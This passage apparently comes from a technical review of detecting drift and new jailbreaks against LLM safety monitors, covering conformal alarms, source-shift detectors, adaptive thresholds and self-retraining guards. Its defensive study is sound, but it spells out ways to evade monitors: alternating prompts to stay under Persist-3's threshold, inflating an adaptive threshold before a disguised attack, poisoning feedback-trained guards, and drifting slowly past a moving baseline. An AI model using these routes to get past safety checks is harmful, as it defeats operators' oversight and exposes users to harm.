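A sequence with this property is a martingale, and *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) defines a martingale by this formula. One of Leong's tests uses *f*(*p*) = 0.3*p*^(−0.7), so its value rises after small p-values and falls after large ones.

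| Prompt | p-value | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 4.64 | 2.26 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 2.44 | 5.52 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 7.54 | 41.6 |

To limit the chance of a false alarm to α, the operator raises the alarm when the capital reaches 1/α (*Betting on Moments*, 2026). For α = 5% that level is 20, so the alarm sounds at the fourth prompt. Because the bets are fair, a gambler who starts with 1 and stops on reaching 20 has an expected capital of at most 1, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20.

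This works only if each multiplier has an average of at most 1 given everything that came before, as *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) states. The condition holds when the scores are exchangeable and the test ranks each one among all the scores so far, because the p-values are then independent and uniform (*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, 2026). Monitoring systems often rank every prompt against one frozen reference set instead. If the reference scores happen to be slightly low, later prompts will tend to get small p-values, and the capital can grow even though nothing has changed. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, by Qian, Cui and colleagues, reports that a betting test of this type raised false alarms on about 18% of streams, against a nominal limit of 5%.

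Ordinary traffic can also violate exchangeability, because users send several related prompts in a session and behave differently at weekends. The test may then correctly detect a change unrelated to attacks.

A long quiet period also delays the alarm. With Leong's function, the logarithm of the capital falls by an average of 0.50 per prompt while nothing changes, so after 100 prompts the capital is about 10⁻²². If every later prompt had a p-value of 0.01, the alarm would take another 27 prompts, compared with two if the test had just started. Leong therefore starts a new bet at every prompt and keeps the latest 50, each with a higher alarm level of 50/α. This test raised false alarms on at most 1% of streams for each classifier. However, the theoretical bound covers at most 50 prompts and assumes that the multipliers are valid, which Leong did not prove for a frozen reference set.

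The choice of reference scores can matter more than the choice of test. When Leong gave both tests the same 500 reference scores, KS took an average of 27.5 prompts to detect weak changes, compared with 35.7 for a simpler betting test that used the scores directly. The betting test had seemed better in an earlier comparison, in which it had 500 reference scores and KS had 100.

### A flood of attacks and a failing monitor

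Leong's main drift experiment tested the sliding-window KS alarm on four classifiers. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of another type. The four classifiers, five types, 20 random seeds and two window sizes gave 800 runs. A run counted as a detection only if the alarm sounded after the change and did not sound on a matching stream with no change. The alarm met both conditions in 694 runs, or 86.8%. With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 prompts.

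The remaining 106 runs all had false alarms, either before the change or on the unchanged stream. In the table, the false alarm rate is the share of unchanged 500-prompt streams that set off the alarm, and delays are measured in prompts and averaged over both window sizes.

| Classifier | False alarm rate | Paraphrased harmful prompts | Harmful prompts in Singlish | Public jailbreaks | Optimised suffixes |
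|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.5% | 28 | 32 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 2.0% | 35 | 33 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 70 | 94 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 8.0% | 86 | 83 | 28 | 28 |

The delays depend on both the classifier and the change, so an operator cannot assume that settings tested on one classifier will suit another. The false alarm rates are high for a busy service, which would get roughly 40 to 190 false alarms a day if it handled a million prompts daily.

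The experiment provides little evidence about whether the alarm can detect a failing monitor, because the new prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts were all harmless. A classifier that works well gives harmful prompts high scores, so the alarm could have sounded because the classifier was still working. Leong therefore describes the result as detecting a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy.

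Some of the new text was not harmful. The fifth type hid harmful passages in long, innocent documents. The software cut each text to 1,000 characters, which left only innocent text in 200 of the 300 examples, but the alarm still sounded. Of the paraphrases Leong checked by hand, 14% to 20% were refusals from the model that was supposed to write them.

In a smaller test, closer to the case that worries operators, Leong streamed harmless prompts followed by 22 attacks with suffixes that had made DeBERTa score them as safe. The alarm on DeBERTa's scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs because most of the attacks scored about 0.01, like harmless prompts. An alarm on Llama Guard's scores, which the suffixes had not targeted, detected the change in 14 of 40 runs. This result fits Leong's finding that a second classifier often disagrees with a fooled one, but all 40 runs reused the same 22 attacks.

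Weak but persistent changes are also hard to detect with the KS test. In a simulation, new prompts had to make up 20% of traffic before the test detected them at least 80% of the time. A cumulative sum reached the same detection rate when new prompts made up only 4% of traffic, after about 930 prompts. Real delays could be longer, because Leong drew the simulated scores from a bell curve and started each detector at the moment of the change. Even 4% is 40 times the attack rate in the example of a million prompts.

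Variety in harmless traffic causes the opposite problem, false alarms. Leong combined general prompts, conversations, code and creative writing, and removed everything that DeBERTa scored above 0.5. The KS test's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on this mixed traffic when its threshold had been set on more uniform prompts. Resetting the threshold on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%, so an operator should calibrate the alarm on the service's own traffic. The cumulative sum's false alarm rate rose to about 100% in one run of this experiment but hardly changed in another, and Leong did not reconcile the two results.

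### Reweighting the calibration data after an alarm

Once an alarm goes off, a developer can label new prompts and retrain the monitor, but that takes time, so Leong tested weighted conformal prediction as an automatic response. The method returns "safe", "unsafe" or, if it can't rule out either, both. It is designed to include the true label 90% of the time. After an alarm, it gives more weight to old calibration prompts that resemble the new traffic.

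The weights come from a second classifier, which is trained to distinguish the old prompts from the new ones by their embeddings. An old prompt gets a high weight, up to 10, if the classifier could easily mistake it for a new one, and a low weight, down to 0.1, if it is obviously old. For three of the four monitors, the classifier separated the two sets perfectly, so all 300 calibration prompts got a weight of 0.1. Equal weights carry no information about the new traffic, but they maximize the effective sample size, a common diagnostic, so a high value can hide this failure.

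The table shows how often the method included the true label when the new prompts were public jailbreaks.

| Monitor | Before the change | After the change, unweighted | After the change, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 82.5% | 98.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 79% | 81% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 54% | 56% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 69% | 76.5% |

The small gains for the last three monitors are at least partly an artefact of the weighting. The formula gives the new prompt a weight of 1, ten times the weight of each old prompt, which makes the method slightly more cautious regardless of the data.

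The embeddings of these three monitors contain between 768 and 4,096 numbers, and a classifier trained on only a few hundred examples can find accidental differences between almost any two sets. Leong showed this for Text-Moderation by randomly splitting unchanged prompts in half. The second classifier distinguished the halves with 94% accuracy on its training data but did no better than chance on other data. Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers prevented the collapse and raised the rate on public jailbreaks to 88.5% for Llama Guard and 89.5% for ShieldGemma.

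These recoveries may be less useful than they look. A method that always returned both labels would always include the true one without classifying any prompt, and Leong did not measure how often both labels were returned. The calibration prompts were also all harmless, while the new prompts were all labelled harmful. Reweighting is meant to correct for changes in how common each kind of prompt is, and harmless prompts give it no sound basis for conclusions about harmful ones.

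### Asking whether any known attack fits

Changes in harmless traffic matter less if the operator looks only at attacks and checks whether they come from a new source. Qian and colleagues define a source as one attack method applied to one protected model. Their detector, Persist-3, keeps a profile of each known source and raises an alarm when no profile fits the recent prompts.

1. It compresses the protected model's activations for each prompt to at most 32 numbers, and measures the prompt's distance from the average of each known source, allowing for that source's usual spread.
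2. It converts each distance into a conformal p-value, which is low when the prompt fits that source badly.
3. For each source, it averages −ln *p* over the last ten prompts. This average is usually near 1 if the prompts come from that source, and higher if they do not.
4. It takes the smallest average, which belongs to the source that fits best.
5. It raises an alarm if the smallest average stays at or above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

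The minimum is necessary because prompts from one known source usually don't match the others, so a detector that responded to any mismatch would raise alarms constantly.

Suppose there are two known sources, A and B. All recent prompts came from A and had p-values of 0.37 against A and 0.01 against B. The attacker then switches to a new method whose prompts have p-values of 0.03 against A and 0.05 against B. The threshold is 2.386, the value Qian and colleagues used for short streams.

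| New prompts among the last ten | Average for A | Average for B | Smaller average | At or above 2.386? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.99 | No |
| 5 | 2.25 | 3.80 | 2.25 | No |
| 6 | 2.50 | 3.64 | 2.50 | Yes |
| 7 | 2.75 | 3.48 | 2.75 | Yes |
| 8 | 3.00 | 3.32 | 3.00 | Yes, and the alarm sounds |

The alarm sounds at the eighth new prompt. From the twelfth onwards, the old prompts no longer affect the decision, because three overlapping windows of ten prompts cover only twelve in total.

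In this example, a switch from A to B raises a false alarm, even though both sources are known. When the last ten prompts include four, five and then six from B, the smaller average is 2.44, 2.80 and 2.44, respectively. Neither source fits the mixture, although each fits its own prompts well.

### Short memory or long memory

Qian and colleagues compared Persist-3 with SR-DKW, a detector that keeps evidence from the whole stream. For each prompt, SR-DKW takes the largest p-value across the known sources, adds an allowance for error in the calibration data, and updates a running total:

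*R*ₜ = (1 + *R*ₜ₋₁)(1 + λ(1 − 2*p*)).

With λ = 0.5, an adjusted p-value of 0.1 multiplies the total by 1.4, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. Many slightly suspicious prompts can therefore together trigger an alarm.

The main experiment covered four protected models and held out each of eleven attack methods in turn. In streams of 1,000 attack prompts that switched to the held-out method halfway, Persist-3 detected the switch in 45.8% of cases and SR-DKW in 64.8%. Neither raised an alarm on any of 1,835 streams from a single known source. Restricting SR-DKW to the last ten prompts reduced its detection rate to 37.7%, which suggests that its longer memory explains much of its advantage. That memory also has a drawback, because in a separate test with fixed thresholds, lengthening the streams from 40 to 1,000 prompts raised SR-DKW's false alarm rate from zero to 14.8%, compared with a rise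 from 0.05% to 1.0% for Persist-3.

Persist-3 detected new methods more often when they differed more from the nearest known method. Across the eleven methods, the correlation between this difference and the detection rate was 0.98. Persist-3 usually missed methods that closely resembled a known one.

Qian and colleagues measured the practical benefit by replaying recorded attacks on Llama 2. An existing detector judged each prompt, and once the new alarm sounded, the system escalated every later prompt in the stream. The table shows the share of originally successful attacks that each combination intercepted.

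| Existing detector | Alone | With Persist-3 | With SR-DKW |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

The gain of 7 to 10 percentage points assumes that escalation always prevents the harmful answer. The gain also could not have been negative, because an extra reason to escalate never lets more attacks through. Every 100 additional escalations caught 5.3 to 7.7 successful attacks. Successful attacks made up 5.9% of all prompts in these streams, so escalating prompts at random might have caught about as many. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not compared their alarms with other triggers calibrated to the same false alarm rate.

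### Mixed streams and imitation

Persist-3 assumes that the stream consists of attacks. Harmless prompts may resemble no known attack, so ordinary traffic could set off the alarm almost at once. An operator could feed it only the prompts that another monitor has flagged, but in the example of a million prompts, about 91% of the flagged prompts would be harmless. A new attack that the other monitor missed would also never enter the stream. Adding harmless traffic as another known source would not help much, because a few new attacks among many harmless prompts would barely change the average for that source.

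The theory also assumes that each source continues for at least twelve prompts. Traffic from several attackers at once would often break this assumption. When streams rotated among known sources every five prompts, Persist-3 raised false alarms on 61% of streams, compared with 2.7% when each source lasted 40 prompts. Interruptions can also hide a new source. When known and new attacks alternated in blocks of twelve prompts, Persist-3 raised an alarm during 45% of the new blocks. With blocks of three, it raised one during only 8%, though 61% of the streams triggered at least one alarm during a new block.

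An adaptive attacker could exploit this by alternating new prompts with old ones from source A. In the worked example, five new prompts in the last ten leave the smaller average at 2.25, below the threshold, so the alarm would never go off. The existing monitor might block the old prompts, but that would barely hinder the attacker unless the service also restricted users after repeated flags.

An attacker could instead try to make new prompts resemble a known source. Qian and colleagues prove that if a new source produces the same distribution of p-values as a known one, no detector that relies on those p-values can tell them apart, however long its memory. The prompts only have to match on the 32 numbers the detector keeps, so they may differ in every other respect, including how often they succeed. None of the experiments included an attacker who could observe the detector and adjust to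 it.

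## Updating a monitor after deployment

When a drift alarm goes off or users report a new jailbreak, the operator can update the defence in three ways. The operator can move the threshold, which changes which scores trigger a block but not the scores themselves. If the defence combines several monitors, the operator can give more weight to those that have performed well recently. The operator can also retrain the classifier, which changes the scores and is the only update that helps against an attack that every monitor scores like a harmless prompt. All three updates depend on information about which recent verdicts were wrong, and attackers can influence some of that information.

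### Moving the threshold

A conformal threshold that the operator sets once loses its guarantee on misses when attackers change their prompts. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, instead adjust the error limit after each labelled case. To control missed attacks this way, an operator starts with a set of calibration attacks and, at step *t*, uses the threshold that would suit a miss rate of αₜ. After learning whether the monitor caught the next attack, the operator updates

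αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target miss rate, γ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. With a 5% target and a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.0095, which makes the monitor stricter, and each catch raises it by 0.0005. One miss cancels 19 catches, so αₜ stays level only if the monitor misses 5% of attacks.

If αₜ falls below zero, the monitor flags everything and cannot miss, so αₜ rises again. If αₜ goes above 1, the monitor flags nothing and misses every attack, so αₜ falls. It can therefore never go more than one step outside the range from 0 to 1. Adding up the updates shows that the gap between the actual and target miss rates over *T* attacks equals the total change in αₜ divided by γ*T*. This gives the bound

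|average error − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γ*T*).

If αₜ starts at 5%, the numerator is 0.96. The bound is 0.096 after 1,000 labelled attacks and 0.0096 after 10,000. The average miss rate could therefore be as high as 14.6% after 1,000 attacks, but no more than about 6% after 10,000. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, collecting 10,000 attacks takes ten million prompts.

The proof does not assume exchangeability, so the bound holds even if an attacker chooses each prompt after seeing the threshold. But it covers only the average miss rate, which a monitor can keep low by blocking most harmless prompts. Suppose there are 999 calibration attacks and attacks in a new disguise score below all of them. The monitor misses the first six disguised attacks, after which αₜ is negative and it flags everything. Once enough catches have raised αₜ, it misses one more attack and goes back to flagging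 everything for the next 19 attacks. The miss rate settles at the 5% target, but if one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, the monitor blocks about 95% of harmless prompts.

Misses can also come in bursts. An attacker might first raise αₜ from 5% to 50% by sending 900 obvious attacks, all of which the monitor catches. The new disguise would then succeed 53 times in a row instead of six. The long-run average would hardly worsen, but the attacker may need only one success.

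The rule also requires labels for missed attacks, which operators rarely have, so the record may contain only the attacks that the monitor caught. Each caught attack raises αₜ by 0.0005, and after 1,900 of them αₜ reaches 1 and the monitor flags nothing. An operator who doesn't look for misses could steadily weaken the monitor by using the rule, while the record shows no errors. False positives are easier to control, because reviewers can check flagged prompts and nearly all unflagged ones are harmless.

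### Reweighting several monitors

An operator with several monitors can average their scores and shift the weights towards the more accurate ones. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024), from the chip maker Nvidia, apply this idea to a group of guard models in *Aegis*. In the standard multiplicative update, monitor *i* has weight *w*ᵢ and suffers a loss ℓᵢ between 0 and 1 on the latest labelled prompt. Its new weight is

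*w*ᵢ × *e*^(−ηℓᵢ),

where η is a learning rate, and the operator then rescales the weights so that they add up to one.

For example, three equally weighted monitors might score an attack at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, for an average of 0.53. If the loss is the distance from the correct score of 1, the losses are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. With η = 0.5, the new weights are 0.40, 0.34 and 0.26, and the same attack would now score 0.59.

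The method comes with a bound on regret, which is the combined monitor's total loss minus the total loss of the best single monitor in hindsight. With *N* monitors and *T* labelled prompts,

regret ≤ (ln *N*)/η + η*T*/8.

A higher learning rate η reduces the first term, which reflects the time it takes to move weight to the best monitor, but increases the second, which reflects overreaction to individual prompts. The best choice of η gives a bound of √(*T* ln *N* / 2). For four monitors and 10,000 prompts, the bound is 83, so the average loss is at most 0.0083 higher than the best monitor's.

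Matching the best monitor doesn't help if they all fail. A weighted average can't exceed the highest score in the group, so if every monitor scores a newly disguised prompt at 0.01, the combined score is 0.01 whatever the weights. The bound still holds, because the best monitor's loss is just as high. Reweighting helps when an attack fools some monitors but not others, as Leong's optimised suffixes did.

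The bound also depends on how the operator counts losses. In the earlier example of a million prompts with 1,000 attacks, a monitor that catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless prompts makes 10,040 errors. A monitor that flags nothing makes only 1,000, so an update that counted all errors equally would move the weight to it. If a missed attack counts as a loss of 100 and a wrong block as a loss of 5, the first monitor's total loss is 54,950 and the second's is 100,000, so the update would favour the first.

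A long record of past losses can make the monitors' weights slow to adjust when attacks change. If one monitor has accumulated 200 fewer units of loss than another, their weights become equal only after the second has accumulated 200 fewer units than the first on new attacks. An operator can avoid this by giving every monitor a minimum weight or by gradually discounting old losses.

### Weekly retraining on the monitor's own labels

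When no existing monitor recognises an attack, the developer has to change a classifier. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested whether a detector can keep up with new jailbreaks by retraining on prompts it has labelled itself. Their data cover February to December 2023 and contain about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from users of a public chatbot.

The stream of attacks is partly simulated. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from an archived website where people shared and voted on jailbreak templates. For each day, the researchers drew ten templates. Half of the draws favoured templates with many votes, to imitate novices, and half favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users. The researchers then added a different harmful request to each copy. Only 76 templates met their criteria, so the average template appears about 40 times.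 The other 900 jailbreaks come from online forums, and the researchers checked the labels themselves.

The miss rate of a detector trained on the first month of data and never retrained rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months. The self-training version, a fine-tuned Llama model with three billion parameters, also began with a month of human labels. Each week it labelled the new prompts, and the researchers added them to the training data as if the labels were correct and retrained the model. For comparison, they retrained another version every week on true labels.

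| Human-labelled data at the start | False positive rate | Caught without retraining | Caught with weekly retraining on own labels | Caught with weekly retraining on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.1% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| One month | 0.3% | 96.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week | 0.3% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| One week | 1% | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |

With a month of initial data, self-training cut misses from 4.2% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and training on true labels did equally well. The data contain fewer than 20,000 harmless prompts, so that false positive rate corresponds to no more than about 20 false alarms.

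Self-training depends on having enough initial data. With only a week of it, self-training could not reach a 0.1% false positive rate, and at 1% it did slightly worse than no retraining. To save computation, Piet and colleagues tried retraining only on the half of the data that the detector was least sure about, but detection at a 1% false positive rate fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, no better than with no retraining. Self-training also worsened a version of the detector that saved computation by training only the model's final layer.

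Piet and colleagues attribute the success to slow drift. If a new template resembles earlier ones, the current detector usually labels it correctly, and the next version learns from that label and becomes more confident. If the detector labels the template harmless, the next version learns that mistake. The heavy reuse of 76 templates probably made the task easier than it would be on real traffic. The researchers also studied only single prompts written by hand, and assumed that attackers do not know about the detector or do not try to evade it. The 0.3% miss rate therefore applies to ordinary drift in the jailbreaks of 2023.

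### Testing what a suspected jailbreak does

Self-training is poor at finding attacks that look entirely new, so Piet and colleagues added a second method, active monitoring. It relies on the fact that a reusable jailbreak, however it is worded, makes a model answer many kinds of harmful request.

1. A moderation service checks the protected model's answers. If an answer looks harmful, the prompt becomes a suspect.
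2. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the request it carries.
3. The system combines the suspected jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, and gives the results to a small model.
4. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system classifies the prompt as a jailbreak.

Step 3 uses varied requests to prevent a common mistake. If the small model ignores a substituted request and keeps answering the original one, all ten answers contain the same kind of harm, so the count stays at one.

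At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring detected 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers. It did worse than the self-trained detector on familiar attacks but much better on AutoDAN and GCG, two automated attacks absent from the data. Among attacks that had produced harmful answers, active monitoring caught 51% from AutoDAN and 79% from GCG, while the self-trained detector caught 10% and 14%, respectively.

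Active monitoring needs no labels or training, but it cannot stop the first use of a new attack because it works only after the protected model has produced a harmful answer. It could supply examples for the next update. When Piet and colleagues used it to relabel the prompts that the self-trained detector had passed, detection rose from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false positive rate rose from 1% to 1.1%. If attacks are rare, that is a poor trade-off for automatic blocking. In the example of a million prompts, it would catch about one more attack and flag about 1,000 more harmless prompts. Sending the flagged prompts to human analysts, as the researchers suggest, makes more sense.

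### Learning a new attack from a few examples

An operator who has found a new attack may have only one or two examples of it. In *Rapid Response*, an early study of this problem, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) had a language model write variations on each example, applying the same trick to different harmful requests. They made 1,000 attempts for each type of attack, then fine-tuned the guard model Llama Guard 2 on the results and on harmless prompts.

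They tested six types of attack on three protected models. After one example of each type, the average attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks of the same types. It fell by a factor of more than 15 on altered versions, such as a cipher that the training examples had not used. Across both sets of attacks, the success rate was about 12% when the guard trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, and about 1.3% when it trained on the full set of variations of them.

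The update appeared to affect harmless users only slightly. Peng and colleagues set the guard's threshold to keep its refusal rate unchanged, and the guard then refused only slightly more of the real users' prompts in the test data. They caution that the guard had probably never trained on prompts from that source before, so some of the benefit may come from learning what those harmless prompts look like.

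Rapid response also lets some attacks succeed before the defence is updated. The researchers assume that the operator can recognise a harmful answer after the user has received it. They conclude that the approach suits misuse that takes many exchanges better than misuse where one answer could cause serious harm. They also warn that attackers who know how the updates work might design attacks to get around them, but they did not test this possibility.

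### Treating unfamiliar prompts as new attacks

Peng and colleagues rely on the operator to find new attacks. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) automates this step by looking for prompts unlike those in the training data. Its guard is a small classifier based on GPT-2. The system measures how far the classifier's internal representation of each prompt is from the average for safe prompts and the average for unsafe ones, adjusting for how much these representations normally vary. If the smaller distance exceeds that of 99% of the training prompts, the system treats the prompt as new and updates a small set of weights added to the classifier.

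In a test with 1,050 jailbreak prompts of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts, the method recognised 95.5% of the jailbreaks as new, with a precision of 96.8%. The guard then needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance on each type of jailbreak, compared with four for Llama Guard. Attacks that used base64 or Zulu took longer. When one guard learned all ten types in sequence, it blocked every test attack of each type when tested just after learning that type.

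The effect on harmless users is harder to judge. The precision figure implies that the system treated about 3.5% of ordinary prompts as new. At that rate, if a million prompts included 1,000 attacks, the system would treat about 35,000 ordinary prompts as new, and fewer than 3% of the updates would come from real attacks. The experiments used only real jailbreaks for updates, so they did not test what happens when unusual but harmless prompts trigger an update. Such prompts may be common, because the training set contained only prompts shorter than 100 characters.

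Yang and colleagues report that the guard's F1 score on ordinary prompts barely changed during updating and was 85% afterwards. Two thirds of those prompts were unsafe, so if the F1 score is for the unsafe class, a guard that flagged everything would score 80%. The guard also scored 80% when the researchers updated all its weights instead of a small set, and that version blocked every jailbreak.

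### Updating during an attack

Many automated attacks refine a prompt over dozens of attempts, using each refusal as a guide. A weekly update comes too late to interrupt such a search. Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025), in *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, use the refusals for defence. A small language model rewrites every prompt before the protected model receives it. The researchers train this rewriter in advance to make harmless prompts clearer and to turn disguised requests back into plain ones, which the protected model is more likely to refuse.

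During use, the system searches each answer for 208 phrases typical of refusals. If it finds one, it treats the prompt as harmful and trains the rewriter to get similar prompts refused. Because an attacker sends many near-copies of a prompt, these updates could all push the rewriter in one direction and make it work badly on other prompts. To prevent this, the method splits each update into a part that repeats the direction of recent updates and a part that is new. It multiplies the repeated part by 0.01 and leaves the new part unchanged.

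The table gives the average attack success rate, as judged by Llama Guard, for four attacks on GPT-4o mini and five on the other models. The attacks ran against the defended system, so they could respond to its refusals.

| Protected model | No defence | Rewriter without live updates | Rewriter with live updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 43% | 28% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 84% | 54% | 35% |
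| Llama 3 70B | 94% | 55% | 32% |

Live updates prevented a large share of the remaining attacks, but about three in ten still succeeded. On harmless questions, Kaneko and colleagues used perplexity to measure how well the protected model predicted good reference answers, with lower scores being better. For GPT-4o mini, the rewriter reduced perplexity from 6.8 to 5.7, and live updates raised it slightly to 5.9. This measure does not count unnecessary refusals, which matter because each one also triggers an update. For example, if the protected model wrongly refuses a question about medication, the rewriter learns to make similar questions fail.

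*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can be updated without retraining. It stores known jailbreaks, summaries of attack strategies and examples of harmful answers, and language models compare new prompts and answers with these records. At regular intervals, the system searches the web for popular jailbreak datasets and new research papers to update the records. When the check on answers catches an attack that the check on prompts missed, the system also stores the prompt.

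When protecting ChatGLM3-6B, the system detected 93.9% of attacks, compared with 72.0% for Llama Guard 4. It also flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, while Llama Guard 4 flagged 0.1%. A language model wrote those harmless prompts, so the rate in real traffic could be quite different. The system takes 6.8 seconds on average to check a prompt and another 3.6 seconds to check an answer. Running both checks costs about $0.009 per query.

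To test the feedback from answers alone, Chang and colleagues started with empty records and no web searches. Detection rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attack prompts. The system learned attacks with fixed templates almost at once, but did much worse on TAP and PAIR, which rewrite each prompt more thoroughly. The feedback also works only when the answer check detects the attack. In a separate test of jailbreaks that had produced unsafe answers, the prompt check missed 13.7%, and the answer check caught only 15.9% of those, so the system would have learned nothing from about five in six of the missed attacks.

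Chang and colleagues tried two kinds of adaptive attack on the prompt check. Adding instructions meant to confuse the check did not reliably work. Replacing words with synonyms helped prompts avoid matching stored jailbreaks, but overall detection rose, perhaps because the changes made the underlying strategy more obvious. Both attacks targeted the system's verdicts rather than its updates.

### Poisoning through feedback

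Updating exposes all these systems to data poisoning. The monitor learns from prompts that users write, so an attacker can try to plant examples that make future versions worse. An attacker who can only send prompts can't do this to a static monitor.

The harm an attacker can do depends on which labels the system adds. Weekly self-training adds both attack and harmless labels, so a disguised attack that gets past the current detector enters the training data as a harmless example. An attacker who sends hundreds of variations can make the next version more confident that they are harmless. GuardrailAgent's prompt records contain only attacks, so a planted entry is more likely to cause false alarms than misses. For instance, someone could publish a dataset of supposed jailbreaks that contains ordinary medical questions and make it look popular enough for the system to collect. The rewriter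 that learns from refusals has a similar weakness, because an attacker could write harmful requests in the style of a particular group of harmless users and cause the system to refuse that group's prompts.

If planted examples make the monitor block many harmless prompts, the operator may respond by raising the threshold or switching off the updates, and the monitor may then miss more attacks. The main experiments on these systems do not include an attacker who plants examples, so the size of the risk is unknown. Their good results come from streams in which every label was either correct or wrong by accident.

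### Slow attacks on a moving baseline

An attacker may not need to plant false examples if the defence treats gradual change as normal. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, studied this problem in groups of AI agents that exchange information, rather than in monitors that score prompts. Their method summarises the group's behaviour at each step as a single number and raises an alarm when the number is too far from a reference average:

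|*S*ₜ − μ| > *k*σ.

The mean μ and standard deviation σ come from a reference period, and *k* sets the sensitivity. A fixed baseline always uses the same early period, while a moving baseline uses the most recent *w* steps.

Suppose σ is 0.05, *k* is 3 and *w* is 200, so a difference of about 0.15 from the baseline triggers the alarm. An attacker raises the average of *S* by 0.0002 per step. The mean of the last 200 steps lags only about 0.02 behind, so a moving baseline rarely raises an alarm, even though the average has risen by 0.4 after 2,000 steps. With a fixed baseline, the average crosses the limit after 750 steps, but a legitimate change of the same size would also trigger the alarm.

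The simulations showed both problems. In a group of five agents that shared answers to questions, some of the correct answers changed over time. A fixed baseline raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned the new answers, while a moving baseline mostly did not. The researchers then made one agent give useless replies in up to 75% of cases. The moving baseline clearly detected this change when it took ten steps, but when it took 800, the group mostly stayed within the baseline's limits. The other agents' accuracy declined and stayed low after the slow attack, whereas it partly recovered after the sudden one.

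Helm and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, enough hostile agents acting slowly enough can shift the group by a given amount, up to a ceiling, without noticeably raising the chance of an alarm above its normal level. They call the dilemma a learning–security trade-off, because a monitor with a fixed baseline treats legitimate learning as an attack, while one with a moving baseline accepts a slow attack as learning. A cumulative sum can also miss a slow attack if its reference moves, since an attacker can keep each step too small to accumulate. They prove the trade-off only for these two kinds of baseline and conjecture that it holds for every monitor.

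Weekly self-training resembles a moving baseline because recent prompts help determine how each version classifies new ones. The theorem does not apply directly to text classifiers, which can change in far more ways than an average can. Still, Piet and colleagues' detector works because it accepts gradual change, which a patient attacker could introduce on purpose.

### When labels may be echoes

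Even without an attacker, self-training can turn a detector's past mistakes into training labels. Dmitriev, Franck and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in an Echo Chamber*, analyse a learner in this position. In each round, the learner publishes a classifier and then receives a labelled example. The label is either true or a replay, meaning the label that one of the learner's earlier classifiers would have given, and the learner cannot tell which. They count a mistake only when the label is true and the current classifier gives a different one.

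Suppose prompts have a severity from 1 to 1,000, and everything at or above an unknown cut-off is harmful. With true labels, a learner can find the cut-off by repeatedly halving the range, making about ten mistakes. This strategy fails when a label might be a replay of an earlier classifier's output. If the first classifier flags everything from 500 up and the second flags everything from 250 up, they disagree about a prompt of severity 300. Any later label for that prompt might be a replay from one of them, so the learner can never be sure of the true label. An adversary can then cause unlimited mistakes by presenting the same prompt repeatedly.

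A more cautious learner avoids this problem by flagging nothing at first and lowering its cut-off only when a prompt it has always classified as harmless arrives with the label "harmful". No earlier version of the learner would have given that label, so it must be true. This learner makes at most 1,000 mistakes, and Dmitriev and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor against the worst adversary. If the prompts arrive at random instead, the expected number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

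The general principle is to trust only labels that can contradict every earlier version of the classifier. By that standard, weekly self-training has no trustworthy labels after the first month, because the previous version of the classifier produces each new label. Self-training worked because those labels were almost identical to the true ones, but an operator cannot confirm this without checking some of them. Active monitoring provides better new information because its labels depend on how a language model responds to the suspected jailbreak and can contradict everything the classifier has learned.

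The theory assumes that genuine labels are always right and that at least one classifier available to the learner makes no errors. Neither assumption holds in content moderation, where reviewers disagree and the line between harmless and harmful is vague. Dmitriev and colleagues also count mistakes in the worst case, so their results show how replays can mislead a learner but don't estimate how often this will happen.

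### Frozen references, audited labels and rollback

One way operators can limit these risks is to keep a frozen reference, such as a set of human-labelled prompts that never enters the training data, and test each new version of the monitor on it before release. If each weekly update reduces the detection rate for old attacks by 0.2 percentage points, comparing the new version with last week's will hardly show the change, but after half a year the detection rate on the frozen set will have fallen by about five points.

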